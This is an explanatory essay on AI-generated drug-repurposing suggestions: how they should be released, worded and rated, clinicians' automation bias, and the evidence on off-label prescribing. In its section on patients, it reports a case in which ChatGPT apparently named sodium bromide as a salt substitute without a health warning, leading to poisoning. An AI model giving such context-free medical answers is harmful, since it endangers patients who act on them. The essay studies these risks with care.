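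Trial size matters because most real benefits are modest. Suppose that 25% of patients die without a drug and 22% die with it, a worthwhile benefit. A trial would need about 3,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With 50 in each group, the measured difference could be off by 17 percentage points in either direction, so a drug that saves lives could appear to increase deaths. For a rare disease, there may not be thousands of patients, so researchers have to rely on larger effects, repeated measurements in the same people, or an outcome that almost never happens without treatment, as with *Balamuthia*.

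Even a large trial tests a treatment only under particular conditions. RECOVERY tested hydroxychloroquine at one dose in people already in hospital, so supporters could still argue that it worked if given earlier. A separate American and Canadian trial gave the drug or a placebo to 821 people who had just been exposed to the virus. About 12% of those on the drug and 14% of those on placebo fell ill, a difference that chance could easily explain. A 28-day trial also can't detect harm that takes years to appear, and its average result may hide a group of patients who respond differently.

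## Deciding who sees a suggestion and how it is worded

Few suggestions will get a large trial, so developers have to decide what to do with the untested ones. The harm from a wrong suggestion depends largely on who sees it. A researcher might lose a few months on an experiment. A doctor can prescribe the drug the same day, and a patient may be able to order it online without asking anyone.

| Audience | What they can do with a suggestion | Review it should have first |
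|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Test it in cells, health records or a trial | Software checks that the cited papers exist and that no journal has retracted them |
| Clinicians | Prescribe the drug off-label | A specialist also reads the papers, and a pharmacologist checks the dose and known harms |
| Everyone | Ask a doctor for the drug, or buy it | All of the above, plus a test of the wording on people like those who will read it |

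A developer who shows suggestions to the public should first review the drugs that people can get without a prescription, even if they score lower. Anyone can buy curcumin or magnesium, but patients can't give themselves a hospital infusion, so a doctor will see that suggestion before anybody acts on it.

### Every Cure's public scores

Every Cure lets anyone download its scores for all drug–disease pairs or browse them on a heatmap, and updates them about every three months. The scores carry a short notice that they indicate "biological plausibility, not repurposing potential". According to a longer disclaimer, they are for research only, aren't medical advice, and need independent scientific and clinical validation before anyone uses them in patients. A patient who sees only the short notice could easily take "plausibility" to mean the drug will probably help.

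Every Cure's staff review 500 to 1,000 opportunities a month, according to the August 2026 slides from the Reagan-Udall Foundation meeting. Reviewing 75 million pairs at that rate would take at least 6,000 years, so people have looked at almost none of the public scores. Even the 81,000 flagged pairs in the imaginary matrix would take 7 to 14 years.

According to Every Cure's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), after a year of running the full process, reviewers had assessed about 8,000 opportunities and carried out 99 medical reviews and 16 "deep dives". A council of physicians, researchers and former regulators had endorsed 11 opportunities, and nine had become active programmes. About one in 730 assessed opportunities was endorsed, but this isn't the software's success rate, because reviewers also consider how feasible a treatment is and how much difference it would make, and some of the ideas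 came from doctors and patients.

By August 2026 there were 14 programmes. The Reagan-Udall Foundation slides name both the drug and the disease for only four of them. The others appear under descriptions such as "beta blocker–neurodegenerative disease". Every Cure may want to keep patients from starting a drug before anyone has tested it, though the slides don't give a reason. Withholding the names of most reviewed candidates is slightly odd, because anyone can look up an unreviewed score by the drug's name.

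Developers can also release scores in stages. The University of Pennsylvania's *Drug Repurposing Impact Project*, which supports Every Cure's work, published its scores for criteria such as economic and regulatory feasibility but kept those for biological plausibility and unmet medical need "temporarily under embargo". Its dashboard lets users decide how much each score counts towards an overall priority. A drug can therefore rise in the list because a user gives more weight to unmet need, even if the evidence that it works hasn't changed.

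### Open release or restricted access

The best argument for openness is that the developer may never have heard of the person who can use a piece of information. This happened with nitroxoline, the antibiotic that killed the *Balamuthia* amoeba in a laboratory screen. After doctors published the first patient's recovery, the mother of a dying child came across the paper and contacted someone named in its acknowledgements, who helped the child's doctor get emergency permission to use the drug. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now recommends nitroxoline for such infections. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation slides, it would not have done so based on one case, and the best estimate is that half of patients now survive, compared with 5% before.

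This case supports publishing patients' outcomes more than publishing scores, because the mother had read about a person who recovered from a disease that kills nearly everyone, not about a high score. CURE ID, the registry where she later reported her child's recovery, is also open to everyone, but its staff review every case before posting it.

One advantage of open scores is that outsiders can check them. If Every Cure keeps each quarterly release, researchers will be able to count the successes and failures in ten years.

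One reason to restrict access is that most high-scoring pairs are probably false, and a developer can't recall a file once people have downloaded it. A clinic selling an unproven treatment could also truthfully quote a high score from a respected nonprofit. Patients with no other options are the most likely to search for their disease, and they would be harmed most by a mistake.

A developer can largely address both concerns by offering the whole dated list as a research download but keeping each suggestion out of any search tool for patients until somebody has reviewed it. A determined patient could still open the file, but patients who search for their disease won't be shown unreviewed drugs.

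### Declining to answer

A system should decline to suggest a drug if it can't find a real paper to support the idea, or if the label warns against the drug for that patient. It should also decline if the person describes an emergency, or would have to give up a treatment that works. In those cases it should explain the problem and say who can help.

Requiring strong evidence before showing an answer can leave many questions unanswered. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks or case reports up to three times and judges whether it has found enough evidence. It found enough for only 45.5% of 4,855 exam questions and 43.8% of 998 questions based on recent case reports. If it answered only when it had enough evidence,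 it would leave more than half of the questions unanswered.

For each of 192 questions, the team also had three physicians judge whether CORA's citations supported its answer, and went with the majority. CORA was right on 143 of the 154 questions where at least one citation seemed supportive, and on 25 of the 38 where none did. Declining to answer those 38 would have avoided 13 of its 24 wrong answers but also withheld 25 right ones. The other 11 wrong answers would still have been given, because most of the physicians found at least one citation supportive.

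### Correcting a suggestion after a retraction

To correct a suggestion, the developer has to know which papers it depends on. This is simple when a language model has listed its references. Software can check them against a retraction database every night and hide any suggestion that cites a retracted paper until a person reviews it.

A score from a knowledge graph is harder to correct. Deleting the retracted finding from the graph doesn't change a model that has already trained on it, so the developer has to retrain the model and compare the results. With quarterly updates, a suggestion could stay online for three months after a retraction, or longer if the graph's sources are slow to remove the paper.

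The corrected entry should stay at the same web address and show the date of the correction, the reason for it, and the old and new scores. If the entry disappears, a doctor who saw it last month won't know that anything was wrong. The developer should also write to everyone who downloaded the list or asked about that drug, which is possible only if it kept their contact details.

### Rating the evidence with GRADE

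Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome at one of four levels. Authors can then match their verbs to the rating.

| Certainty | What it means | Matching words |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate | "reduces deaths" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | "probably reduces deaths" |
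| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | "may reduce deaths" |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. Reviewers lower the rating for five reasons: risk of bias, results that disagree, evidence about different patients or outcomes, too few patients, and signs that negative studies went unpublished. They can raise the rating if the effect is very large, if it increases with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

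In health records, metformin was associated with a 33% lower hazard of Alzheimer's disease. Under GRADE, the certainty of this evidence would start at low and fall to very low, because the team chose its comparison group in a way that could have produced the result. Most AI suggestions come with only a path through a knowledge graph, which can't be rated under GRADE because it isn't an estimate of an effect in patients. Their entry should read "no evidence in people".

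A low GRADE rating means that researchers don't know the size of the effect, so a suggestion needs a separate estimate of the probability that it works. People often misread a low rating as meaning that the drug probably fails, and they also mistake ratings for recommendations. The evidence for nitroxoline would rate poorly, since it comes mainly from a few patients and a laboratory, but recommending the drug makes sense when the alternative is almost certain death.

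### Numbers and words

Most people find probabilities easier to understand as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases out of a stated total. "The positive predictive value is 7.4%" becomes "of 1,000 suggestions like this one, about 74 are right and 926 are wrong". In 1998 Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave doctors diagnostic problems in both forms. The doctors solved 10% of the problems stated in percentages and 46% of those stated in natural frequencies.

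The same approach works for benefits and harms. In the RECOVERY trial, baricitinib cut patients' relative risk of death by about 9%. Out of every 1,000 patients, 136 died without the drug and 124 died with it, so it prevented 12 deaths per 1,000. Both figures are accurate, but only the deaths per 1,000 let a patient weigh the benefit against side effects, provided those are also given per 1,000 patients.

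Words are less reliable. European drug leaflets call a side effect "common" if it affects between 1% and 10% of users, but patients typically guess that it affects far more. "Promising" has no official meaning. A laboratory scientist may use it for an idea that deserves another experiment, while a patient may take it to mean that the drug will probably work. In a 2015 trial, Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues gave Americans the same facts about a new drug, with or without the word "promising" or "breakthrough". Adding either word roughly doubled the share who thought the drug was very or completely effective.

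### Do clinicians follow wrong advice?

Doctors often fail to notice when a suggestion is wrong, so how developers word it matters more. The evidence for this comes from controlled studies, most of which concern diagnosis.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and question its answers. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the cases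 where they appeared by about 28 points.

Chanda and colleagues found that physicians were more easily misled by a wrong answer when they thought a citation supported it. The 46 physicians in their study answered skin disease questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations and could change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no supporting citation kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported CORA kept it in only 8 of 23.

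The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so those who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support. But no citation could truly have supported a wrong answer. The team thinks papers about the right disease or drug made CORA's mistakes look well founded. Suggestions for new drug uses nearly always come with such papers.

Clinicians accept wrong AI advice at very different rates across studies. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, the participants were mostly nurses, and they accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the right ones. Physicians who used an AI that could run its own searches and tools trusted it in 23.9% of the cases it got wrong, according to *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical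 Decision Making* (2026). In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists relied on the AI too little. They took its advice in only 10% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, though they kept their own answer in 86% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong.

Experience makes doctors less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 trainees in breast imaging, in which the odds of following a wrong estimate were 91% lower for advanced trainees than for beginners. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists first saw ten mammograms with correct suggestions that they believed came from an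 AI. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Doctors may come to trust a chatbot in the same way if it handles everyday medical questions well before it suggests a drug for a rare disease, and few doctors have much experience with any one rare disease.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the most reassuring result, from a trial with lung pathologists. Across 5,264 readings with AI help, the pathologists corrected 477 diagnoses they had got wrong without it. The AI was wrong in 120 readings, and a pathologist dropped a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in only 12 of them.

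CORA was wrong about 2% of the time, whereas about 93% of the flagged pairs in the imaginary matrix are false. Suppose doctors accepted 64% of the true suggestions and 35% of the false ones, the rates at which CORA's users changed their answers when they disagreed with it. Out of 1,000 flagged pairs, they would accept about 48 of the 74 true ones and 328 of the 926 false ones, so about seven in eight accepted suggestions would be false. Doctors may well be warier of an unproven treatment than of a diagnosis, but they would have to be much warier to offset so many false suggestions.

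### Whether explanations and confidence figures help

Developers often hope that an explanation will let doctors spot mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms.

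| What the radiologists saw | Gain in accuracy over no AI | How often their diagnosis matched a wrong AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points, within chance | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 2.5 points, within chance | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 12.2 points | 30% |

The step-by-step version did best, partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned that way (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the plain answer). When the team looked only at cases where all three forms were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. The list of possibilities is more worrying, because radiologists who saw it were much more likely to end up with the AI's wrong first choice, even though a list looks cautious and resembles how doctors normally think.

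Other evidence on explanations is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched how good the AI was, often with the help of explanations or signals of certainty. In three of those 11, clinicians also sometimes relied on the AI too much.

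The test closest to drug repurposing is a small study of TxGNN's explanations, in which 12 experts judged 16 predictions. Huang and colleagues found that showing the chain of genes and diseases behind a prediction improved the experts' accuracy and raised their confidence from 2.4 to 3.5 out of 5. The experts also took longer, 58 seconds per prediction compared with 18, which suggests that they were reading the explanations. Eleven of the 12 found the predictions and explanations valuable.

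Only four of the 16 predictions were wrong, too few to show whether the explanations also made experts more willing to accept false ones. The improvement in accuracy was barely significant (P = 0.044), and the team did not adjust for testing several outcomes. A useful repeat would include mostly false predictions, as a real list does, and count how many of them each expert accepted with and without the explanations.

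Confidence figures change what doctors do, but not always for the better. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, clinicians overrode only 1.7% of the predictions the system presented with 90% to 99% confidence. Rarely overriding the system is good if its confidence figures are calibrated, but if a chatbot attaches 95% confidence to a suggestion with a 2% chance of being right, nearly everyone may accept it without question.

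Even showing a model's uncertainty can make doctors trust it more. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* describes software that outlines infected areas on spine scans. When nine physicians could also see how unsure the software was, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and they took about 39 seconds per scan instead of 45. The added trust may have been justified, but neither it nor the faster reading is evidence that they made better decisions. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, extra information had no significant effect on physicians' confidence in their decisions.

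Until there is better evidence, a developer should show a probability only after checking it against outcomes, and should put the main reason for doubt next to it. Chanda and colleagues propose three other designs, which nobody has properly tested yet: flagging weak search results, marking whether a source proves the claim or only covers the same subject, and requiring an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer.

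### What happens when patients get the advice directly

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and took for three months. He became paranoid, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks in hospital before recovering. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal.

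Nobody has a record of the man's conversation, so it isn't clear what answer he got. His doctors think he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the advice may have been correct for a use the man didn't have in mind. Telling him what the substitute was for, and plainly telling him not to swallow it, would have been far more useful than a general warning about AI.

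OpenAI responded by citing its service terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and its terms of use, which state that people should not rely on its output as a sole source (Live Science, *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*). The company also said it was training its products to prompt people to seek professional advice (Live Science, *Diagnostic dilemma*). One case can't show how often such poisonings happen, and the models involved are long out of date.

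Studies disagree on how often chatbots warn people, mostly because they count different things. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested 15 models from several years in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. Fewer than 1% of answers from 2025 models carried a medical disclaimer, down from more than 26% in 2022, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* (2025). But the study didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, according to EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*. Reis (2026) did count such advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, and found that 97% of 908 answers from four models in July 2025 recommended consulting a professional. Those answers were to people with undiagnosed symptoms, so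 someone who asks whether a particular drug might help a known disease may not get the same advice.

More disclaimers might not make much difference. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants generally found advice credible despite its disclaimers, and moving or bolding the disclaimer had no significant effect. Participants also trusted medical and wellness content more than financial content.

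Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Five contained wrong advice, and between 11% and 36% of participants judged each of these accurate. The worst result was for a headache with disturbed vision, which can be an emergency. Disclaimers made some people more likely to want a second opinion, but only in some conversations, and a tentative tone made little difference. The disclaimers varied in wording and the researchers didn't assign them at random, so the study is only a rough guide. It still gives developers little reason to rely on a standard disclaimer such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose".

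### One suggestion, written badly and then well

TxGNN's suggestion of amyl nitrite for nephrogenic syndrome of inappropriate antidiuresis (NSIAD), the rare disorder in which the kidneys retain too much water, shows how much depends on wording. An invented but typical summary might read:

> AI has identified amyl nitrite as a promising treatment for NSIAD, with a confidence of 99.5%. The drug targets NPR1, a key gene in fluid balance. Always consult your doctor.

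Here the raw score has become a confidence figure, about 50 times too high on reasonable assumptions. The gene makes the idea sound established, and the last sentence could appear under any suggestion, good or bad. Nothing tells the reader that the evidence includes no patients. The summary is also risky because shops in many places sell amyl nitrite or similar chemicals as "poppers", so a reader could try the idea at home. A better version would be longer:

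| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Inhaled amyl nitrite, an old angina drug, might help people with NSIAD get rid of excess water and keep their blood sodium at a safe level. |
| Evidence level | No evidence in people. The idea comes from a computer score and a chain of links between genes and diseases. The developers report no patient with NSIAD who has taken the drug. |
| Probability | Of 100 suggestions with this score, about 2 would turn out to be right. This is a rough estimate, and the true number could be anywhere from less than 1 to about 17. |
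| Main doubt | The drug's effect lasts only a few minutes, while NSIAD is a lifelong condition. This makes success less likely than the score alone implies. |
| Known harms | It can cause a sudden drop in blood pressure, fainting and severe headache, and can stop the blood from carrying enough oxygen. Taking it with sildenafil or similar drugs can be fatal. |
| What not to do yet | Do not take or prescribe amyl nitrite for NSIAD outside an approved study. Do not stop limiting fluids or change any other treatment because of this suggestion. |

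## Deciding whether to prescribe off-label before a trial

A doctor who reads a carefully worded suggestion still has to decide whether to prescribe the drug, and US law leaves that decision almost entirely to the doctor. In *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*, a report for Congress, Bodie (2021) explains that the FDA regulates drugs and their manufacturers, while the states regulate doctors. Once a drug is on sale for one disease, a doctor may generally prescribe it for another, though the FDA restricts the prescribing of a few risky drugs.

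Doctors may prescribe a drug off-label only if the FDA has approved it for some other use. The FDA has not approved nitroxoline, the antibiotic that kills the *Balamuthia* amoeba, so American doctors get it through a programme for investigational drugs, according to CDC's *Clinical Care of Balamuthia Infection*.

Off-label treatment is often standard care. Bodie describes a 2018 comparison of cancer drug labels with a reference work that Medicare relies on. Of the 451 uses of 43 drugs listed as accepted in the reference work, 56% were off-label, and the researchers considered 91% of those well accepted. Off-label prescribing is also common for children, because companies have often tested drugs only in adults. *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population* reports rates from 3.3% of prescriptions in one Italian study outside clinics to 94% in an Irish intensive care unit for newborns.

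Even standard care can rest on weak evidence. *Recommendations on Off-Label Drug Use in Pediatric Guidelines* examined 605 recommendations, of which 523 favoured the off-label use. Where the guidelines rated the evidence with GRADE, about nine in ten ratings were low or very low.

### How often the evidence is weak

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, used a national survey of what US doctors prescribed in 2001 and for which diagnosis. They studied the 100 most used drugs and 60 others picked at random (Dartmouth Medical School, 2006). About 21% of use was off-label, and 73% of that had little or no scientific support (95% confidence interval 61% to 84%). Their standard was fairly lenient, because a use could count as supported if doctors had merely observed that it worked in practice.

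Newer figures suggest that off-label prescribing is at least as common now. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, analysed 1.6 million US prescriptions from 2016 to 2021. They classed 44% as off-label because the drug was prescribed for a condition not on its label. The figure fell to 25% when they counted only prescriptions for patients who had none of the conditions on the label. They didn't grade the evidence behind these uses.

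They also report that 54% of prescriptions were contraindicated, meaning the patient had a condition in which the drug's risks outweigh its benefits. This figure seems much too high. Their database probably also counts milder cautions, since it lists 17 contraindications for the stomach-acid drug omeprazole, whose US label lists very few.

The best evidence on harm comes from Quebec, where an electronic record system prompted doctors to enter their reason for each new prescription and for stopping it. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) followed 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. Doctors prescribed 11.8% of these off-label, and 80.9% of the off-label prescriptions lacked strong evidence, according to The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown*. The researchers counted an adverse event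 when a drug was stopped because of a side effect.

| Use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Hazard ratio against on-label use |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30 to 1.60) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37 to 1.72) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | Not given in the abstract | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38) |

Poorly supported off-label use comes with about 11 more adverse events a year for every 1,000 people taking a drug than on-label use does. Nearly all new AI suggestions would be in the poorly supported group.

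Part of this gap may reflect the patients rather than the prescribing. Tobias Dreischulte, a pharmacist quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, points out that people who get drugs off-label are probably already more vulnerable, which may be why trials excluded them. This makes it harder to tell how much harm off-label prescribing itself causes, but it shouldn't reassure a prescriber much, because their patient may be vulnerable in the same way.

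### Why "already approved" doesn't mean safe

The FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* explains that "safe" means the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use. If a suggestion is wrong, the drug has no benefit in the new disease, and even a mild side effect makes the patient worse off. The drug's risks can also be different in the new disease.

| What differs in the new use | Example |
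|---|---|
| Dose | In a small Brazilian trial for COVID-19 in 2020, 39% of patients on high-dose chloroquine died, compared with 15% on a lower dose |
| Duration | A week of steroid tablets rarely does lasting harm, but months of them can thin the bones |
| Age | Antipsychotics raise the risk of death in older people with dementia |
| Pregnancy | The blood pressure drug losartan can injure or kill a fetus |
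| Organ function | Metformin can cause a dangerous build-up of acid in people with severe kidney disease |
| Other drugs | The antibiotic clarithromycin can raise simvastatin to levels that destroy muscle |
| Supply | Demand for hydroxychloroquine in March 2020 left some people with lupus unable to fill their prescriptions |

Doctors still prescribe drugs despite well-known warnings. According to NEJM Clinician, 4% of Americans aged 65 or over received an antipsychotic in 2024, up from 2.7% in 2015, although some had a condition the drug is approved to treat.

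Drug interactions deserve particular care because people with rare or advanced diseases often take many drugs already. In the Quebec study, patients on eight or more drugs had over five times the adverse event risk of those on one or two, according to McGill University's *BEWARE*.

Shortages harm people the prescriber never meets. One prescription doesn't affect supply, but a suggestion that spreads online can lead to thousands of prescriptions, as happened with leucovorin after officials promoted it for autism. Before prescribing a drug that other patients depend on, a doctor can ask a pharmacist whether it is already scarce.

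### The decision, step by step

The order below puts the questions that rule out most suggestions first.

| Step | Question | Reason to wait or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity and speed | What will probably happen without the drug, and how soon? | The disease is mild, or slow enough to allow a trial |
| 2. Remaining options | Has the patient tried the treatments that have better evidence? | A better-tested treatment remains |
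| 3. Evidence | What has anyone observed in patients like this one? | Only a score or a proposed mechanism supports the idea |
| 4. Reversibility | What is the worst likely harm, and would it end if the patient stopped? | The harm could be permanent |
| 5. Trials | Is a trial of this or another treatment open to the patient? | The patient could join it |
| 6. Consent | Does the patient understand the odds and the source of the idea? | The patient thinks the drug is proven |
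| 7. Goal | What will improve, by how much, and who will measure it? | Nobody can tell success from failure |
| 8. Stopping date | When will the drug stop if it misses the goal? | The patient couldn't stop safely |
| 9. Reporting | Who will record the result, including a failure? | Nobody has agreed to do it |

A single reason to wait doesn't necessarily rule out prescribing off-label. A dying patient may reasonably accept permanent harm, and a mechanism alone might justify trying a very safe drug. A doctor who prescribes despite a reason to wait should write down why.

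Bodie notes that patients who can get a drug off-label may not want to risk getting a placebo in a trial. This fear makes sense only if the drug probably works. If a suggestion has a 7.4% chance of being right, like the flagged pairs in the imaginary matrix, a patient given the placebo most likely loses no benefit and avoids the drug's side effects. The doctor should also check whether taking the drug now would disqualify the patient from another trial later.

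When asking for consent, the doctor could say, "No study has tested this drug in people with your disease. A computer suggested it, and of 100 suggestions like this one, about seven turn out to be right." Bodie says Congress could consider requiring doctors to tell patients when a use is off-label. A 2021 Chinese law allows off-label use when no better treatment exists, evidence supports it and the patient consents. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* cites one obstetrics department where the proportion of off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 30% to 9% among inpatients after the law. A before-and-after comparison in one department can't show that the law caused the drop.

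The doctor and patient have to agree on a goal and a stopping date before the first dose, because hope makes it easy to find some improvement afterwards. A patient trying magnesium for migraine, for example, could keep a headache diary for a month, then take the supplement for 12 weeks and stop unless attacks had fallen by at least one a month. With a prescription drug, the doctor can enforce the stopping date by prescribing 12 weeks of tablets with no refills. Patients need to come off some drugs gradually, and the doctor should plan that at the start too.

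### What CURE ID can and can't show

CURE ID, the free registry of off-label treatment, is the obvious place to report the result. The FDA's *CURE ID App Lets Clinicians Report Novel Uses of Existing Drugs* says the registry collects outcomes when doctors use drugs for new conditions, in new populations, at new doses or in new combinations. According to *CDRC and CURE ID FAQs*, from the nonprofit Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a report requires answers to only seven questions, and 20 more are optional. The form leaves out the patient's identity, and reports of adverse events also go to MedWatch, the FDA's system for reporting side effects. Doctors must still file any other reports the law requires.

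C-Path describes the registry's purpose as "rough cut" hypothesis generation and says that disappointing results are as important to enter as good ones, but people are unlikely to enter them as often. Suppose that 100 patients take a useless drug and 30 get better anyway. If doctors report half of the recoveries and a tenth of the failures, the registry will hold 15 successes and 7 failures, an apparent success rate of 68%. Nobody can correct this without knowing how many people took the drug. Side-effect databases have the same weakness, as *Safety Profile of the Trastuzumab-Based ADCs* acknowledges about its European data.

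The registry's hospital records for COVID-19 largely avoid selective reporting, because the project set out to include every eligible inpatient at participating hospitals, but they have other problems. CURE ID's *Data Brief* covers the first 12,129 cases, including 602 patients who received baricitinib. Doctors tended to give that drug to sicker patients, so a simple comparison could make it look harmful even though trials showed that it saves lives. The project also altered the dates to protect privacy, so it is harder to account for improvements in care during the pandemic. Some entries are plainly wrong, including a heart rate of one beat a minute and a body temperature of 19.1°F.

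Even the case for nitroxoline is less clear than the two recoveries suggest. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation slides, other patients died despite taking the drug, many of them abroad after long delays in getting it. The 5% survival rate from before nitroxoline is also too low a benchmark, because doctors diagnosed many of the earlier patients only after death. Among those diagnosed and treated while alive, perhaps a fifth survived. If survival with nitroxoline were 50%, using that benchmark would give each recovery a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 instead of 10. Prescribing nitroxoline still makes sense for a disease this deadly, but its effect is very uncertain.

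### One suggestion, two patients

Suppose that two patients receive the same suggestion, with the same 7.4% chance that the drug works for their disease. One has an aggressive form, about three months to live and no treatments left. The other has a mild, long-lasting form and can expect to live for decades. A simple estimate of what each stands to gain is

expected net benefit = (chance it works × gain if it works) − (chance of serious harm × loss if harmed).

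The other numbers are also assumptions, with gains and losses measured in months of good health.

| | Dying patient | Patient with mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the drug works | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Gain if it works | 24 months | 6 months, from feeling 5% better for ten years |
| Chance of serious harm | 10% | 2% over ten years |
| Loss if harmed | 3 months | 60 months |
| Expected net benefit | 1.78 − 0.30 = +1.5 months | 0.44 − 1.20 = −0.8 months |
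| Chance of working needed to break even | 1.3% | 20% |

The drug is a reasonable risk for the dying patient but not for the patient with mild disease, even though the dying patient is five times as likely to be seriously harmed. The dying patient could lose only three months of life and could gain two years. The patient with mild disease could gain very little and could lose decades of good health, so the suggestion would need to be about 16 times as likely to be right to justify prescribing the drug.

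Even a dying patient should refuse the suggested drug if it has only a 1% chance of working. The patient should also refuse if taking it would rule out joining a trial of another drug with a 15% chance of the same benefit. That lost chance would be worth 3.6 months, more than twice what the suggested drug offers.

A stopping date can change the decision for the patient with mild disease. Suppose the risk of harm builds up evenly over ten years, and three months is long enough to tell whether the drug works. If the patient stops at three months unless the drug is working, the expected harm falls from 1.20 months to about 0.12, and the net benefit becomes +0.3 months. This works only for slow harms, such as thinning bones, because stopping at three months is too late to prevent a harm like liver failure in the first few weeks.

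The net benefit also depends on recognising when the drug isn't working. If 30% of people on a useless drug feel better at three months and keep taking it, the expected harm rises to 0.44 months and almost exactly cancels the benefit. An n-of-1 trial would expose many of these false successes.

The patient with mild disease can also wait. If a reliable trial came first, the patient would take the drug only if it worked, and the expected net benefit would be about 0.07 × (6 − 1.2), or about 0.3 months, minus any harm from the delay. A patient who will die before the trial results are available gains nothing by waiting.

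### Early access or waiting

Many patients who are told to wait for a trial will wait indefinitely because nobody is planning one. Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025) explain why in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*. Trazodone is an old antidepressant that American doctors mostly prescribe for insomnia, and at least 85% of its 24 million US prescriptions in 2019 were off-label. A manufacturer that ran a trial could lose those sales if the trial failed, and would have to share the gains with every other company selling the generic drug if it succeeded.

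Trazodone also shows that early off-label use can fail to produce the missing evidence. Americans spent about $195 million on it for insomnia in 2019, roughly ten times the typical cost of a trial for drug approval. Experts still disagree about whether it works. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises against it, while two systematic reviews found it effective. Doctors learned very little from millions of prescriptions because nobody compared the patients with a proper control group.

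Supporters of early access also argue that a dying patient has the right to take a risk a healthy person would refuse. I find this persuasive when the patient knows the odds, but desperate people are easily misled about them. Even the National Health Council, a coalition led by patient organisations, told the FDA in 2026 that candidates found by computer should count only as hypotheses until there is clinical evidence. It warned that publicising them could cause "premature demand" and unsupported use.

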